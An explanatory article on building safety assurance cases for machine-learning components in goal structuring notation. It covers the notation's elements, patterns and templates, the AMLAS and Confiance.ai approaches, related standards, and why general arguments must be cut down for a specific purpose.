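# Assurance cases for machine-learning components: building an argument in goal structuring notation and fitting it to one purpose

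## Assurance cases, goal structuring notation and what machine learning changes

An assurance case is a reasoned argument, supported by evidence, that a system will operate as intended for a defined use in a defined environment. Engineers write one when someone else, such as a regulator licensing a nuclear plant or a railway about to put new signalling into service, has to decide whether to rely on a system that could do harm. An assurance case about safety is called a safety case. A security case has the same form but addresses attacks. More recently, engineers have begun to write assurance cases for machine-learning components, whose behaviour comes from a model trained on data rather than from rules a programmer wrote.

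The definition above is taken almost word for word from the *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021), published by the Safety-Critical Systems Club, a British association of safety engineers. The standard defines a claim as a statement, true or false, that the author puts forward. Evidence is information, or a concrete product of the work such as a test report, offered in support of a claim. An argument is a connected series of claims meant to establish an overall claim. Broad claims rest on narrower ones, and the narrowest rest on evidence. The definition includes use and environment because a safety case for a car on public roads does not justify driving the same car across a quarry.

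Before the 1990s engineers set out these arguments almost entirely in prose, which was often unclear and badly structured, according to the University of York's account, *The Goal Structuring Notation (GSN)*. Researchers at York first tried to apply the scheme of the philosopher Stephen Toulmin, who had analysed arguments into claims, the grounds for them and the warrants that connect the two. Their industrial partners wanted to show reasoning at several levels of detail, so the York group combined Toulmin's ideas with a technique from requirements engineering, in which analysts break a high-level goal for a system into smaller goals. The result was goal structuring notation (GSN). Early users drew it inconsistently. Tim Kelly's 1998 doctoral thesis defined the symbols clearly and set out a method for building an argument with them. Users from industry and universities published a community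 standard in November 2011. The second version, in January 2018, made clarifications and small corrections. The third, in May 2021, developed the notation for splitting an argument into modules, which York had first worked out in the early 2000s, and added ways to argue about confidence and to record challenges. GSN is now the most widely used graphical notation for assurance cases, according to *ACCESS* (2024), a paper on engineering safety-critical systems around their assurance cases.

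### The elements and how they connect

GSN has six core elements. Each is a shape with an identifier and a short text inside it.

| Element | Shape | What the text holds |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Rectangle | One claim, written as a full sentence |
| Strategy | Parallelogram | A brief description of how a goal follows from the goals beneath it |
| Solution | Circle | A reference to an item of evidence, written as a noun phrase |
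| Context | Rectangle with rounded ends | A definition, a statement of scope, or a reference to a document that supplies one |
| Assumption | Oval marked "A" | A statement that the author deliberately leaves without support |
| Justification | Oval marked "J" | The author's reason for a claim or a strategy |

Two kinds of arrow join the elements of the argument. The "supported by" arrow has a solid head and runs down the page from a conclusion to its support. It can run from a goal to another goal, a strategy or a solution, but from a strategy it can run only to a goal. A solution, which is a piece of evidence, therefore always backs a stated claim. The "in context of" arrow has a hollow head and runs sideways from a goal or strategy to a context, an assumption or a justification.

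The Safety-Critical Systems Club gives "System X can tolerate single component failures" as an example of a goal. To build a small, complete argument for this goal, suppose that System X is a controller with three identical processors and a voter. Each processor computes the same command for a machine, and the voter is a simple circuit that passes on any command on which at least two processors agree.

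The goal is at the top, with two context elements beside it. One refers to the design description, which explains what System X is. The other defines "tolerate" to mean that, after the failure, X either keeps issuing the correct command or stops the machine. The strategy beneath the goal is "Argument over each type of component". A justification attached to the strategy states that two cases are enough because the design contains only processors and a voter. An assumption, also attached to the strategy, reads "The processors fail independently of one another". The strategy leads to two goals. The left-hand one is "If one processor fails, the voter still passes on the correct command", and its solution is the report of a test in which engineers made each processor fail in turn. The right-hand one is "If the voter fails, the machine stops", and its solution is the report of a similar test on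 the voter.

Each level of the diagram gives reasons to believe the level above it, and the two lower goals together are meant to be sufficient for the top one. Without the right-hand goal, the argument fails, because the voter is itself a single component. A sceptical reader would probably challenge the assumption, though. Three processors that run the same program share its bugs, and a voter will pass on a wrong command that all three have computed. The diagram does not remove that weakness, but it shows the assumption in an oval marked "A", where a reviewer is unlikely to miss it.

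A goal may not support itself, even indirectly, but one goal or solution may support several parents. Context and assumptions apply to the element they are attached to and everything beneath it, so nothing lower in the argument may contradict them. A justification applies only to the element it is attached to. The claims make up the argument, and a strategy only explains the step from one claim to the next. The Club compares it to the note "divide both sides by y" between two lines of algebra. A hollow diamond under a goal or strategy means that the author has not yet developed it. Other symbols mark placeholders and choices in reusable arguments.

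Kelly's method for building such a structure from the top down has six steps: stating a goal; recording the basis on which it is stated; choosing a strategy; recording the basis for that strategy; elaborating the strategy into new goals and repeating the process for each; and stopping when a goal is narrow enough for evidence to settle it. The Club illustrates the method with an industrial press in a fictional plant. The top goal is that the press is acceptably safe to operate there, with the press design, its operation and the plant as context. One strategy is to address every operating hazard that the engineers have identified, such as the drive machinery trapping the operator's hands. Another is to argue that the press complies with the applicable regulations and standards. The branch for the drive machinery hazard includes the claim that a safety cage surrounds the moving parts, and an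 inspection report is part of the evidence that completes the branch. "Acceptably safe" is deliberately left undefined in the top goal because the argument underneath gives the phrase its meaning.

The author often gets most of the way down the argument and finds that the evidence does not quite cover the lowest claim. If a search turns up nothing better, the Club advises weakening the claim until the evidence covers it, then working back up through every goal that depended on it. The top claim may end up weaker as well.

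The Safety-Critical Systems Club's introduction, *What is the Goal Structuring Notation (GSN)?*, says that companies that adopt GSN find that developers, assessors and certification authorities understand the argument better and agree on it sooner. The Club offers no measurements to support this, and it has an interest in the notation. In the GSN standard, the Club warns that drawing an argument in GSN does nothing to establish that the argument is true. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the British inquiry into the 2006 loss of a Nimrod aircraft over Afghanistan, called GSN useful for presenting a complex safety argument. He also complained of charts that were yards long and top goals that assumed the safety they were supposed to prove.

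### Why conventional software assurance does not carry over

Goal structuring notation is not specific to any technology, so an engineer can use its six shapes to draw a neural network's safety argument, but deciding what to write inside them is difficult.

Conventional software assurance relies on traceability. In the V-model, the usual scheme for safety-critical development, engineers split a system's requirements into requirements on its parts, build the parts, and then test upwards from the parts to the whole system. *The Missing Link to Safe AI Homologation* (Locherer, Kordovan and colleagues, 2026), a paper on certifying AI safety components for industrial machinery, explains that this works because a reviewer can trace each requirement to a particular piece of software or hardware. If a camera system uses a neural network to detect a person kneeling in front of a machine, no identifiable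 part of the network implements "kneeling", because the behaviour is spread over weights that also produce everything else the network does. In *Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems using Machine Learning*, a presentation of an industrial case study at Siemens, Zeller says that such models are hard to assure partly because they are difficult to divide into blocks that people can understand, and partly because their behaviour is highly non-linear, which limits what an engineer can infer from a passed test about similar inputs.

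Writers on the subject call this problem the "semantic gap", but they do not all define it the same way. Locherer and colleagues define it as the lack of a specification that gives a concrete relation between inputs and outputs. Burton and Herd, in *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning* (2023), use an older and broader definition, the gap between the functionality people intend and the functionality they specify when their intentions are more varied than the specification. Under this definition, the gap has three causes: the environment is complex and unpredictable; so are the system and its interactions with other machines and with people; and the system takes over decisions from a human who understood their context. None of these is specific to machine learning, and a hand-written program for driving in city traffic would have all three. But engineers tend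 to use machine learning where they cannot write the specification. Nobody can define a pedestrian in terms of pixel values, so engineers train a model on pictures of pedestrians.

The images then serve as the specification. Zeller calls this "specification by example", and Burton and Herd treat the datasets as an implicit specification. A fault in the data is therefore a fault in the specification, and an assurance case needs an argument about the data, much as older cases needed one about the requirements document. That argument has to address whether the engineers collected the data in places like those where the system will work, whether the data include the rare conditions that provoke errors, whether the test data are independent of the training data, and whether the labels are correct, including whether wrong labels are more common for one class of input than another. Synthetic images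 help with the labelling problem because they come with labels, but they may not resemble the real world closely enough.

A trained model can also be dangerous when nothing in it has broken. ISO 26262, the main functional-safety standard for road vehicles, deals with faults such as a failed chip or a bug in the code. But a detector that overlooks a cyclist in low sun may have run every instruction correctly. Burton and Herd therefore start from a companion standard, ISO 21448, which covers weaknesses in the intended function itself. Such a weakness stays dormant until a "triggering condition" in the environment exposes it. Redundancy, the remedy in the voter example, does little here because three copies of one model that receive the same image will all overlook the same cyclist.

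### Where the uncertainty comes from

Burton and Herd sort the uncertainty about a machine-learning component by origin. Some comes from the environment, which nobody can model completely. For a vehicle, this includes the weather and the behaviour of other road users. Some comes from observation, because sensors are noisy and have limited resolution and field of view. The rest comes from the technical system, above all the model, which may generalise badly to inputs unlike its training data or give different outputs for nearly identical inputs. The model's confidence scores are not a safe guide either, because a classifier that assigns a probability of 0.99 to its answers need not be right 99 times in 100.

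All of this feeds what Burton and Herd call assurance uncertainty, a lack of knowledge about whether the argument itself is complete and valid. They give it a mathematical form. Let M be the model and i an input. Let A(i) mean that the input meets the assumptions about the environment and the rest of the system, and let G(i, M(i)) mean that the model's output meets the guarantees required of it. Ideally G would hold for every input that satisfies A. No realistic model achieves this, so the condition for acceptable safety becomes a matter of probability:

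P( G(i, M(i)) given A(i) ) ≥ AC

where AC is the acceptance criterion and the probability depends on how often each input turns up in use. That last part is what engineers do not know. What they can measure is the failure rate λ on a finite set of test samples, each of which counts equally. If 1 − λ is at least AC, they infer that the model is safe enough. The inference holds only as far as the test samples resemble the inputs the system will meet.

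A hypothetical example shows how much a detector's failure rate can differ between a test set and the place where it is used. Suppose the detector fails on 0.1 per cent of images in clear air and 5 per cent of images in fog, and the criterion is 99.5 per cent success. On a test set with 1 per cent foggy images, it fails about 0.15 per cent of the time and meets the criterion. At a harbour where one image in five is foggy, the same detector fails about 1.1 per cent of the time and misses the criterion. A larger test set with the same proportion of fog would reduce the statistical error around 0.15 per cent but would not correct the mistaken assumption about how often fog occurs.

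Burton and Herd present an argument in GSN that includes these matters. The top goal is that the machine-learning function meets its safety requirements. Context elements specify those requirements, such as locating hazardous objects to within 20 centimetres, with a limit on how often the function may miss that tolerance. Assumptions record the operating environment and the quality of the sensor readings, so the fog would have to be recorded there. The strategy is to show that the engineers have identified the function's insufficiencies and their causes, and have reduced them or limited their effects. One of the goals beneath it is that the requirements on the model are complete and consistent, and another is that the data are sufficient both to train the model and to test it. A conventional software argument would have something like the goal about requirements but no counterpart to the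 one about data.

### Standards that call for an argument

The assurance argument is central to UL 4600 and ISO/PAS 8800. Locherer and colleagues list these two documents and ISO/IEC TR 5469 as the first on AI and safety to mandate such an argument, but "mandate" is too strong for ISO/IEC TR 5469, a 2024 technical report that offers general guidance on AI in safety functions across industries.

UL 4600, *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2023), covers how to build and evaluate a safety argument for vehicles that drive without human supervision, whether or not they use machine learning. The current version is the third edition, and its main addition was autonomous trucks. The publisher, UL Standards & Engagement, announced it in *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600* (2023).

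ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence*, applies only to mass-produced road vehicles, but it covers any safety-related AI inside them and concentrates on machine learning. One clause deals with assurance arguments, and an annex gives an example of one. The first edition, from December 2024, is still in force. ISO marked it for revision in February 2026 and the next month received a proposal for a vocabulary that would be the first in a series of standards numbered 8800.

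The introduction to the 2024 edition explains why it relies on an argument. The committee thought that applications of AI in vehicles were too varied, and the technology was changing too quickly, for it to specify in detail what process or product would bring the risk low enough. ISO therefore sets out principles from which each project has to construct its own argument.

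## Writing the general argument: placeholders, choices and the available patterns

Most of the argument for System X, the controller with three processors and a voter, would also work for other controllers. An engineer assuring a different one would probably keep the top goal and the strategy, and change only the system's name, the components and the number of goals at the bottom. A general argument keeps the shared parts and marks the ones that change. GSN has extra symbols for this, and its users call an argument written with them a pattern.

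### Symbols for what is still open

A placeholder is a gap in the text of an element. The author writes the name of the missing information in curly brackets and adds a small triangle at the bottom of the element to mark it as uninstantiated. For example, the top goal for System X becomes "{System} can tolerate single component failures". An engineer who reuses the goal replaces "{System}" with a real system's name and deletes the triangle. A placeholder can also stand for a whole class of evidence. In an example from the Safety-Critical Systems Club, the solution to a goal about a failure rate reads only "Quantitative Evidence". Engineers can then supply either a fault tree, which shows the combinations of faults that could cause a failure, or a Markov model, which calculates how likely a system is to move between working and failed states.

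The hollow diamond of the core notation marks a goal or strategy as undeveloped, which is different from being uninstantiated. "System X can tolerate single component failures", with nothing beneath it, is fully instantiated but undeveloped. "{System} can tolerate single component failures" is developed once it has a complete tree of equally general goals and solutions beneath it, but it remains uninstantiated. An element can have both gaps, in which case the author overlays the two symbols. An engineer can often remove a triangle by looking up the title of a document, while removing a diamond means finding an argument and the evidence for it.

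Three more symbols go on the arrows and leave the structure itself open.

| Symbol on the arrow | Meaning | If it has no label |
|---|---|---|
| Solid ball | Repeat what lies beyond the arrow as many times as the label states | One or more times |
| Hollow ball | Include what lies beyond the arrow or leave it out | (needs no number) |
| Solid diamond | Choose m of the n branches that start here | Any number from one to all of them |

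In a pattern made from the System X argument, the arrow below the strategy would carry a solid ball labelled "number of component types" and lead to a single goal, "If {component} fails, {System} issues the correct command or stops the machine". For System X the number is two. An author who wants to allow zero repetitions has to write "0..x" beside the ball. This rule is sensible because an argument over every hazard in an empty list would look complete but establish nothing. The symbols also work on "in context of" arrows, so a definition or an assumption can be optional.

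A diamond labelled "1 of 3" means that any one of three goals is enough to support the parent. The label can contain a placeholder. A ball above the diamond repeats the whole choice, and a ball on a branch below it repeats only that branch. An engineer with five requirements, each needing either a test or a proof, would put the ball above the diamond.

The diamond is easy to leave out by mistake. In core GSN, a goal with two strategies side by side under it needs both. If the author meant them as alternatives and forgot the diamond, the diagram requires more evidence than the author intended. A reviewer who guesses at the intention may make the opposite error and accept one strategy when the goal needs both.

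The Club requires engineers to remove or resolve all of these symbols before they deliver the final argument, with one exception for templates.

### Patterns and templates

Under the standard, a pattern's author must supply a description as well as a diagram. The Club lists twelve topics for the description, from the pattern's name and intent to its known uses and related patterns, but the standard does not fix the format. Two of these topics help most to prevent misuse. "Applicability" covers the circumstances in which an engineer may use the pattern, the assumptions behind it and the contextual information it needs. "Consequences" covers the work that remains after an engineer has used the pattern, including any assumptions that someone still has to justify.

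A template is a special kind of pattern for arguments that repeat the same structure many times. Templates were new in version 3 of the notation, according to *Goal Structuring Notation Standard Changes from Version 2 to Version 3* (Safety-Critical Systems Club (SCSC), 2021). An engineer fills in an ordinary pattern before delivering it, but may deliver a template's general diagram unchanged, triangles included, along with a set of instantiation data, usually a table. The data must settle every placeholder, repetition, option and choice. The published template must not contain any undeveloped elements. It must also be possible to use the data to expand the diagram into an ordinary GSN argument that obeys all the core rules.

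In the Club's worked example, which concerns aircraft software, the top goal is that a piece of software is acceptably safe to operate within a system. Below that, the template has one goal for each hazard the software may contribute to and, below each hazard, one goal for each way it may contribute. The table for the fuel control software lists two hazards. The software may contribute to fuel starvation in three ways, through its management of fuel distribution, the pumps and the cut-off valve, and to fuel exhaustion in two, through fuel monitoring and jettison. The template's one hazard goal therefore expands into two goals, and its one contribution goal into five.

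The same table lists three hazards for the brake control software, but the column for the software's contributions reads "TBD" throughout. "TBD" is acceptable in a draft but invalid in a published argument. A blank cell is worse, because a reader cannot tell whether the author left it empty on purpose or forgot to fill it in. The table also does not record whether to include the template's optional context element for a safety requirement, so the Club calls its own example ambiguous on that point.

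The general argument for a machine-learning component nearly always starts as a pattern rather than a template, because a template requires every line of argument to be complete already, and the author can rarely say in advance what evidence will exist.

### By stage of development: AMLAS

The writer of a general argument for machine learning has to choose its main branches. One option is to follow the order in which engineers build the component. AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems), a method from the University of York, does this in six stages, each with its own GSN pattern. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) sets out the method in full.

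| Stage | Top claim of the pattern | Claims beneath it | Artefacts that fill it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Scoping | {ML component} satisfies its allocated system safety requirements in the defined environment | None of its own; the strategy divides the argument into development and deployment | Descriptions of the system, the environment and the component; allocated safety requirements |
| 2. Requirements | Development of the model satisfies the allocated requirements | The machine-learning safety requirements validly express the allocated ones; the model satisfies them, both for performance and for robustness | Machine-learning safety requirements; results of validating them |
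| 3. Data | The data for developing and verifying the model are sufficient | The data requirements are sufficient; the data meet them for relevance, completeness, accuracy and balance | Data requirements and their justification; three data sets; data generation log; validation results |
| 4. Learning | The development of the learnt model is sufficient | The model satisfies its requirements on the internal test data; the type of model, its parameters and the development process are appropriate | The model; development log; internal test results |
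| 5. Verification | The model satisfies {ML safety requirement} | Verification is independent of development; the model meets the requirement on the test data; formal verification demonstrates {formally specified properties} | Verification data and their justification; test results; formal verification results |
| 6. Deployment | Deployment of the component in the system satisfies the allocated requirements | Differences from the expected hardware and software do no harm; integration testing is sufficient and the tests pass; a through-life process manages any broken assumptions | Deployment assumptions log; platform specification; validation report; integration test plan and results |

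The six stages contain 18 activities, and a letter code identifies each of the 36 artefacts that these activities use or produce. Twelve of the artefacts are the six patterns and the six arguments made from them. The codes also appear on the pattern elements, so an engineer can see which document belongs in which placeholder. For example, the context element for the system description might become "System and architecture report 2.04".

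The finished argument is structured differently from the process. The scoping pattern divides directly into the requirements pattern (stage 2) and the deployment pattern (stage 6). The verification pattern (stage 5) sits under the requirements pattern, once for each requirement. The data and learning patterns (stages 3 and 4) are attached at the side, to the context elements that name the data and the model. A GSN symbol called an assurance claim point marks each attachment, and the attached argument gives reasons to trust the data or the model. Good data therefore support the claim that the model is safe only indirectly, by giving a reason to believe the evidence for it.

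Paterson and colleagues illustrate the patterns with a detector that finds stop signs in images from a car's camera. Scoping begins with the vehicle, for which the engineers decide how many missed signs per 1,000 miles would be acceptable, perhaps by comparison with a careful and competent human driver. They also estimate how many signs the car will pass in that distance. The camera supplies many frames of each sign, so the detector can miss the sign in some frames and the car can still stop in time. The detector has three safety requirements. It must detect a stop sign on the planned path in 95 per cent of the frames in which one exists within 80 metres. The probability of reporting a sign that does not exist must be below 1 per cent in each frame. The reported position must be within 1.2 metres of the true one.

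The figure for false reports shows how much these requirements depend on the rest of the vehicle. At 30 frames per second, a rate of 1 per cent would mean a false stop sign report about every three seconds. That is tolerable only if the software that decides to brake waits until several frames show a sign, and if the detector does not repeat its mistakes from one frame to the next. This is why the scoping pattern includes the system description as context.

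At stage 2 the engineers translate the three requirements into terms they can apply to a model. The example uses mean average precision, a score from 0 to 1 that reflects missed objects, false detections and the accuracy of the boxes the detector draws around objects. The performance requirement is a score of at least 0.90. The robustness requirement is the same minimum score across six features of the environment: rain, fog, the angle of glare, ambient light, how much of the sign is hidden and how badly it is damaged.

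This translation is the weakest step in the example. A single average can hide a shortfall in one of the three quantities that the safety requirements treat separately. The score also measures position by the overlap between the predicted box and the true one, whereas the safety requirement is in metres. Paterson and colleagues recognise that the engineers must show that meeting the threshold satisfies all three requirements. For position, they propose showing that an overlap too poor for the threshold also breaks the 1.2-metre limit. But the argument needs the converse, that a detector which meets the threshold stays within 1.2 metres. This reasoning belongs under the pattern's claim that the machine-learning requirements validly express the allocated ones, but an engineer can still support that claim with a bad argument.

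The data pattern turns the requirements into demands on the images, such as having samples of every viable combination of the six environmental features. The listed levels allow 1,728 combinations before the engineers exclude any impossible ones. In the example, images with heavy rain are scarce, so the developers add synthetic ones. Because the images come from Germany, the developers also have to remove those with signs that do not appear on British roads.

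Some of the demands conflict. The top claim about data covers the development data, the internal test data that the developers use to compare candidate models, and the verification data that they must not see. Claims beneath it require the data to be complete and balanced. But Paterson and colleagues explain under stage 5 that verification data need not be complete or balanced, because these data should over-represent difficult but realistic cases. An engineer who fills in the balance goal should therefore state which data sets it covers.

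In the learning pattern, the development log is the evidence for the claims about the type of model, its parameters and the development process. The log is the developers' own account of their decisions, so it can show that they had reasons, such as choosing a model that had worked in another driving application, but not that the reasons were good. The test results are stronger evidence, although developers who compare many candidate models on the same internal test data will tend to pick one that happens to suit those data.

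The argument therefore relies heavily on verification, for which the patterns allow two sorts of evidence. In the example, the verifiers test the detector on hard images, such as obscured signs in fog and low light. They also use formal verification, a mathematical proof that a property holds, to find how much added fog the detector can withstand on each verification image. Paterson and colleagues acknowledge that these proofs need a great deal of computation and do not yet scale to many of the neural networks in industrial use. The pattern also has goals to show that the test platform resembles the real one and that the formal model represents the network and its environment, since otherwise a correct proof about the wrong model would be accepted.

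Deployment may make the detector worse, because the device in the example car runs a lighter software library that stores the model's weights at lower precision. The engineers therefore repeat the verification on the device itself. The last branch covers monitoring during operation, both of the component's performance and of wider changes that might make the original safety requirements unsuitable.

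AMLAS is for supervised models that engineers train offline, using labelled data, before the models are used. Paterson and colleagues focus on conventional components such as image classifiers rather than large language models. They leave reinforcement learning and unsupervised learning to future extensions, though other researchers have applied the method to a reinforcement-learning system for treating sepsis. AMLAS also takes the system's safety requirements as given. The scoping pattern records this as an assumption, and engineers need other guidance to support it.

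### By property: Confiance.ai

Confiance.ai, a French research programme on trustworthy AI for critical systems, organised its general arguments around the desired properties of a component. *Justifying trust in AI/ML system using Engineering Models and Assurance Cases* (Adeljouma, Chenevier and colleagues, 2022) begins with a model of the engineering workflow, which shows each activity and the items it consumes or produces, such as a data set, a trained model or a test report. The engineers then work out which properties each item should have and how each activity could fail. Every property becomes a goal, such as "The {ML system} is {robust}" (the paper writes placeholders in angle brackets).

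An engineer can replace the placeholder "{ML system}" in that goal with "stop-sign detector" and keep much of the argument. But replacing "{robust}" with "explainable" requires a different argument, because a proof that noise cannot change the detector's output does not help show that people can understand the detector.

Under the goal, the programme collects the known strategies for showing the property. Each strategy leads to its own tree of goals and solutions. The tree also determines which verification activities the engineers must add to the workflow to produce the evidence in those solutions. Adeljouma and colleagues allow several strategies for one goal and note where each applies and what its limitations are. *Assurance Cases to face the complexity of ML-based systems verification* (Mussot, Jenn and colleagues, 2024) develops the same link between workflow, properties and argument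 far enough for software to generate a verification plan from it.

*Uncertainty in Assurance Case Pattern for Machine Learning* (Idmessaoud, Farges and colleagues, 2024), a companion paper, also uses robustness as its example. It describes the general argument as a template that offers choices in a tree structure. In the stricter terms of the GSN standard, an argument whose choices are still open is a pattern. The paper points out that at the beginning of a project the product owner has only this tree for planning verification, and that the tree contains many methods at different levels of readiness.

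Suppose the top goal of such a tree is "The stop-sign detector is robust". A context element has to define "robust" by listing the disturbances, such as fog or small changes in pixel values, and stating how far the output may change. An unlabelled solid diamond below the goal means that the engineer must take at least one of three branches.

In the testing branch, the claim is that the detector keeps its required score across the whole range of each disturbance, and the solutions are the test results and a justification of the test data. Engineers can use this branch for any disturbance they can photograph or simulate, but they learn how the detector behaves only at the points they have tested.

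The formal branch claims that no sufficiently small change to an image can change the answer. For a classifier f and an image x from a chosen set, the claim is

f(x′) = f(x) for every x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε

where ‖x′ − x‖ measures the distance between the two images and ε is the largest change under consideration. The solutions are the proof and evidence that the mathematical model matches the network in the car. The proof covers every possible image within that distance, including ones that nobody has photographed. It does not cover an image further away, and dense fog may alter far more pixels than ε allows.

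The third branch, adversarial search, uses a program that looks for a small change that defeats the detector. The claim is that the program found none within the limit, and the solution is a record of the search. Engineers can run this search on networks too large for a proof, but the evidence is weaker because a better search might have succeeded.

All three branches use the word "robust", but they establish different things. A detector can satisfy the formal claim but fail in fog, or do well in the fog tests but fail when a few pixels change. The definition of "robust" in the context element determines which branches are relevant. If it is vague, the engineer can choose whichever branch takes the least work.

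### What each arrangement covers and misses

AMLAS covers the steps from a hazard on the road to a component running in a vehicle, so an engineer who follows it is unlikely to forget the data or the deployment hardware. It offers less help with methods. For example, one goal in the learning pattern is to show that the type of model is appropriate, but the pattern does not include alternative ways to show this. Paterson and colleagues themselves say that open questions include how to define precise metrics for safety requirements and how to justify data requirements on safety grounds.

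A property argument in the style of Confiance.ai covers methods better, because it presents several of them together with their limitations. But showing that a component has a property does not show that it is safe. For example, a detector that never reports a stop sign is perfectly robust to fog, because fog never changes its output. Engineers need a separate argument to show which properties the vehicle needs and to what degree. Even with a full set of property arguments, they would still have to support the claim that the set is complete. The workflow model helps by giving every item a place where engineers can attach properties, but they still have to decide which properties to require.

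Engineers can combine the two arrangements by putting a robustness argument from a property library under the goal for the model's robustness requirements in the AMLAS requirements pattern. AMLAS would then supply the hazard, the environment and the definition of robustness, and the library the methods. The combined argument is sound only if both parts define robustness the same way. A proof about small changes in pixel values would not support the requirement in the stop-sign example, which is about rain, fog and damaged signs.

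### Other published patterns

Some general arguments cover matters that neither arrangement treats in much depth. Adelard, a British safety consultancy, has published templates for autonomous systems in a notation called claims, arguments, evidence, which serves roughly the same purpose as GSN. According to Paterson and colleagues, the templates concentrate on the requirements for a machine-learning component and on an architecture in which a safety monitor watches the autonomous system. The monitor is useful where engineers cannot show that the model itself is good enough, because part of the claim can rest on a simpler device that intervenes when the model goes wrong. The monitor needs its own argument, including reasons to expect that it will detect the model's failures.

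A narrower pattern, from York, covers interpretability, meaning how far people can understand a model's behaviour. It supports the claim that a model is interpretable enough for its context. The engineer has to show that the explanation uses the right method and format, and that it reaches the right audience in the right setting at the right time. A chart that helps a developer find errors in a data set may be useless to a doctor with two minutes to decide on a treatment. In a safety case, this argument would normally support a larger one, for instance one that depends on a person overruling the model.

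Paterson and colleagues also describe a more quantitative template by Dong and colleagues, which combines a structured search for hazards with fault trees to derive failure probabilities for machine-learning components. These probabilities suit a top claim with a quantified limit, provided that the engineers know how often each kind of input occurs in use. The engineers did not know this for the detector at the foggy harbour. Paterson and colleagues criticise both Dong's template and Adelard's for giving no guidance on how to connect the argument to the activities of developing a model.

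*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) extends the idea to AI systems whose behaviour developers discover largely through evaluation. It has four patterns. One is for discovery-driven evaluation, another is for systems that keep changing, and a third is for deciding whether a system falls within an acceptable threshold. The fourth, for marginal risk without ground truth, covers how much risk a system adds compared with a baseline when there are no known correct answers to score it against. AMLAS is little help with the fourth, because supervised learning and its tests depend on labels.

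The same paper presents its templates as modules that engineers can reuse across systems and contexts by substituting only the particular claims and the evidence. This is too optimistic if it means that nothing else needs to change. In one example from the Club's guidance on joining modules, the upper argument requires a property to hold seven days a week, but the lower argument supports it only for operations from Monday to Friday. The join is invalid even if the lower argument is complete and its evidence is sound.

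## Why the general argument has to be cut down, and what may be removed

A general argument contains more than any one component needs. The robustness pattern for the stop-sign detector has branches for tests, a proof and an adversarial search because its author could not know which detector it would be used for. An engineer who wants to support a decision about a particular car has to remove some of these branches, and some reasons for removing them are better than others.

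One reason is that the general argument leaves its claims and their support unspecified. "The {ML system} is {robust}" is neither true nor false until the placeholders are filled in, just as "x is greater than 5" is neither until x has a value. Even with the placeholders filled in, the choice beneath the goal may still be open. A reader then knows only that some selection of the branches would be enough, not which branches the engineers rely on, and so cannot say which test result would refute the argument.

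That rules out open choices, but cutting the argument needs a separate justification. An engineer could close every choice by completing all the branches and keeping them. The argument would then be about an actual component, but it would be as large as before.

### Counting the variants

Completing every branch is often impossible because the alternatives conflict. Confiance.ai's robustness argument offers three criteria for what counts as robust and two norms, which are ways of measuring how far one image differs from another. Engineers can then use one of five families of design method, which build robustness into the model, or verify the model after training. If these choices are exclusive and independent, the number of variants is

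3 × 2 × (5 + 1) = 36

The criteria and norms alone give "the detector is robust" six different meanings. The design methods also conflict, because each affects how engineers build the model. A team that worked through all five methods separately would collect evidence about five detectors, but only one will be installed in the car.

The figure of 36 is only a rough guide, since the choices are not fully independent. Some methods give a guarantee for one norm only. Take the two most common norms in research on robustness. The Euclidean norm ‖d‖₂ of a change d is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the values in the image. The maximum norm ‖d‖∞ is the largest change to any single value. For an image with n values,

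‖d‖∞ ≤ ‖d‖₂ ≤ √n × ‖d‖∞

Suppose a method guarantees the detector's answer for every change with a Euclidean norm of at most ε. By the inequality, it also guarantees the answer for every change with a maximum norm of at most ε/√n. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so the converted bound is about 388 times smaller. In the other direction, a guarantee for maximum norms up to ε also holds for Euclidean norms up to ε, but the converted guarantee excludes a change of ε to every value, which has a Euclidean norm of about 388ε. An engineer who needs one norm therefore gains little from a method designed for the other.

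If each of the five families worked for only one norm, and verification after training worked for both, there would be 3 × (5 + 2) = 21 variants. The choices also may not be exclusive, since a team can use a design method and then verify the result. That adds five routes and raises the original count to 3 × 2 × 11 = 66. All of these counts are for one property of one component.

Older technologies offer fewer options because practice has already eliminated most of them. IRT Saint Exupéry was a partner in the Confiance.AI programme, which ended in September 2024. Its summary of the programme, *Confiance.AI Project*, explains that trust in AI cannot yet rest solely on practices validated by use and standards. Engineers therefore have to eliminate options themselves on each project. Settling on one criterion and one norm removes 30 of the 36 variants. If the purpose needs two norms, the engineer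 should write two goals, each with its own support.

### Effort, weak steps and reuse

Every branch also adds work, because a team using the Confiance.ai scheme has to carry out the verification activities for every strategy it keeps. Certification already takes more time and money than any other part of developing safety-critical software, according to *DesCert* (Shankar, Bhatt and colleagues, 2022), the report of an American defence research project on building software together with its evidence.

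Extra evidence can still be useful. Fog tests and a proof about small pixel changes cover different inputs, and a detector that passes both deserves more trust than one that passes only one of them. The effort is wasted when a branch concerns a property outside the claim or repeats something that other evidence has settled. Engineers have little guidance for branches between these extremes. In *I came, I saw, I certified*, Sivakumar, Belle and colleagues (2024) found only limited work comparing patterns on cost and confidence when several fit the same claim. They propose a tool that would choose among patterns much as testers look for the smallest set of tests that finds the most defects.

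Size also makes an argument harder to check. Sivakumar and colleagues mention a preliminary safety case for airport surface surveillance that ran to 200 pages. The standard warning is the Nimrod, an aircraft in which a duct carrying air at 470 °C ran dangerously close to a fuel tank. In 2006, leaking fuel ignited on one Nimrod 90 seconds after it had refuelled in flight, killing all fourteen people on board. Shankar and colleagues argue that the safety case drew attention away from the simple requirement to keep fuel and sources of ignition apart.

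Haddon-Cave (2017), in a speech to the Nuclear Industry Association, listed "bureaucratic length" and a failure to see the wood for the trees among the faults of military safety cases. But he also listed a lack of input from the people who operated the equipment, which a ten-page document can also have. The Nimrod is good evidence that a hazard can go unnoticed in a large safety case, but weaker evidence that a shorter one would have revealed the duct. There is also little research to settle the matter. Sujan and colleagues (2016) cite studies that found a lack of evidence that safety cases of any length are effective for regulatory oversight.

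A reused branch can also look sound but be wrong for the new component. Paterson and colleagues warn that inappropriate reuse of an argument can be dangerous, because an argument holds only in its stated context. Suppose a branch rests on a verification report for a model that engineers trained once and then froze. If another team reuses the branch for a detector that keeps learning on the road, the report may be out of date after the first update, even though it still accurately describes the model the engineers tested.

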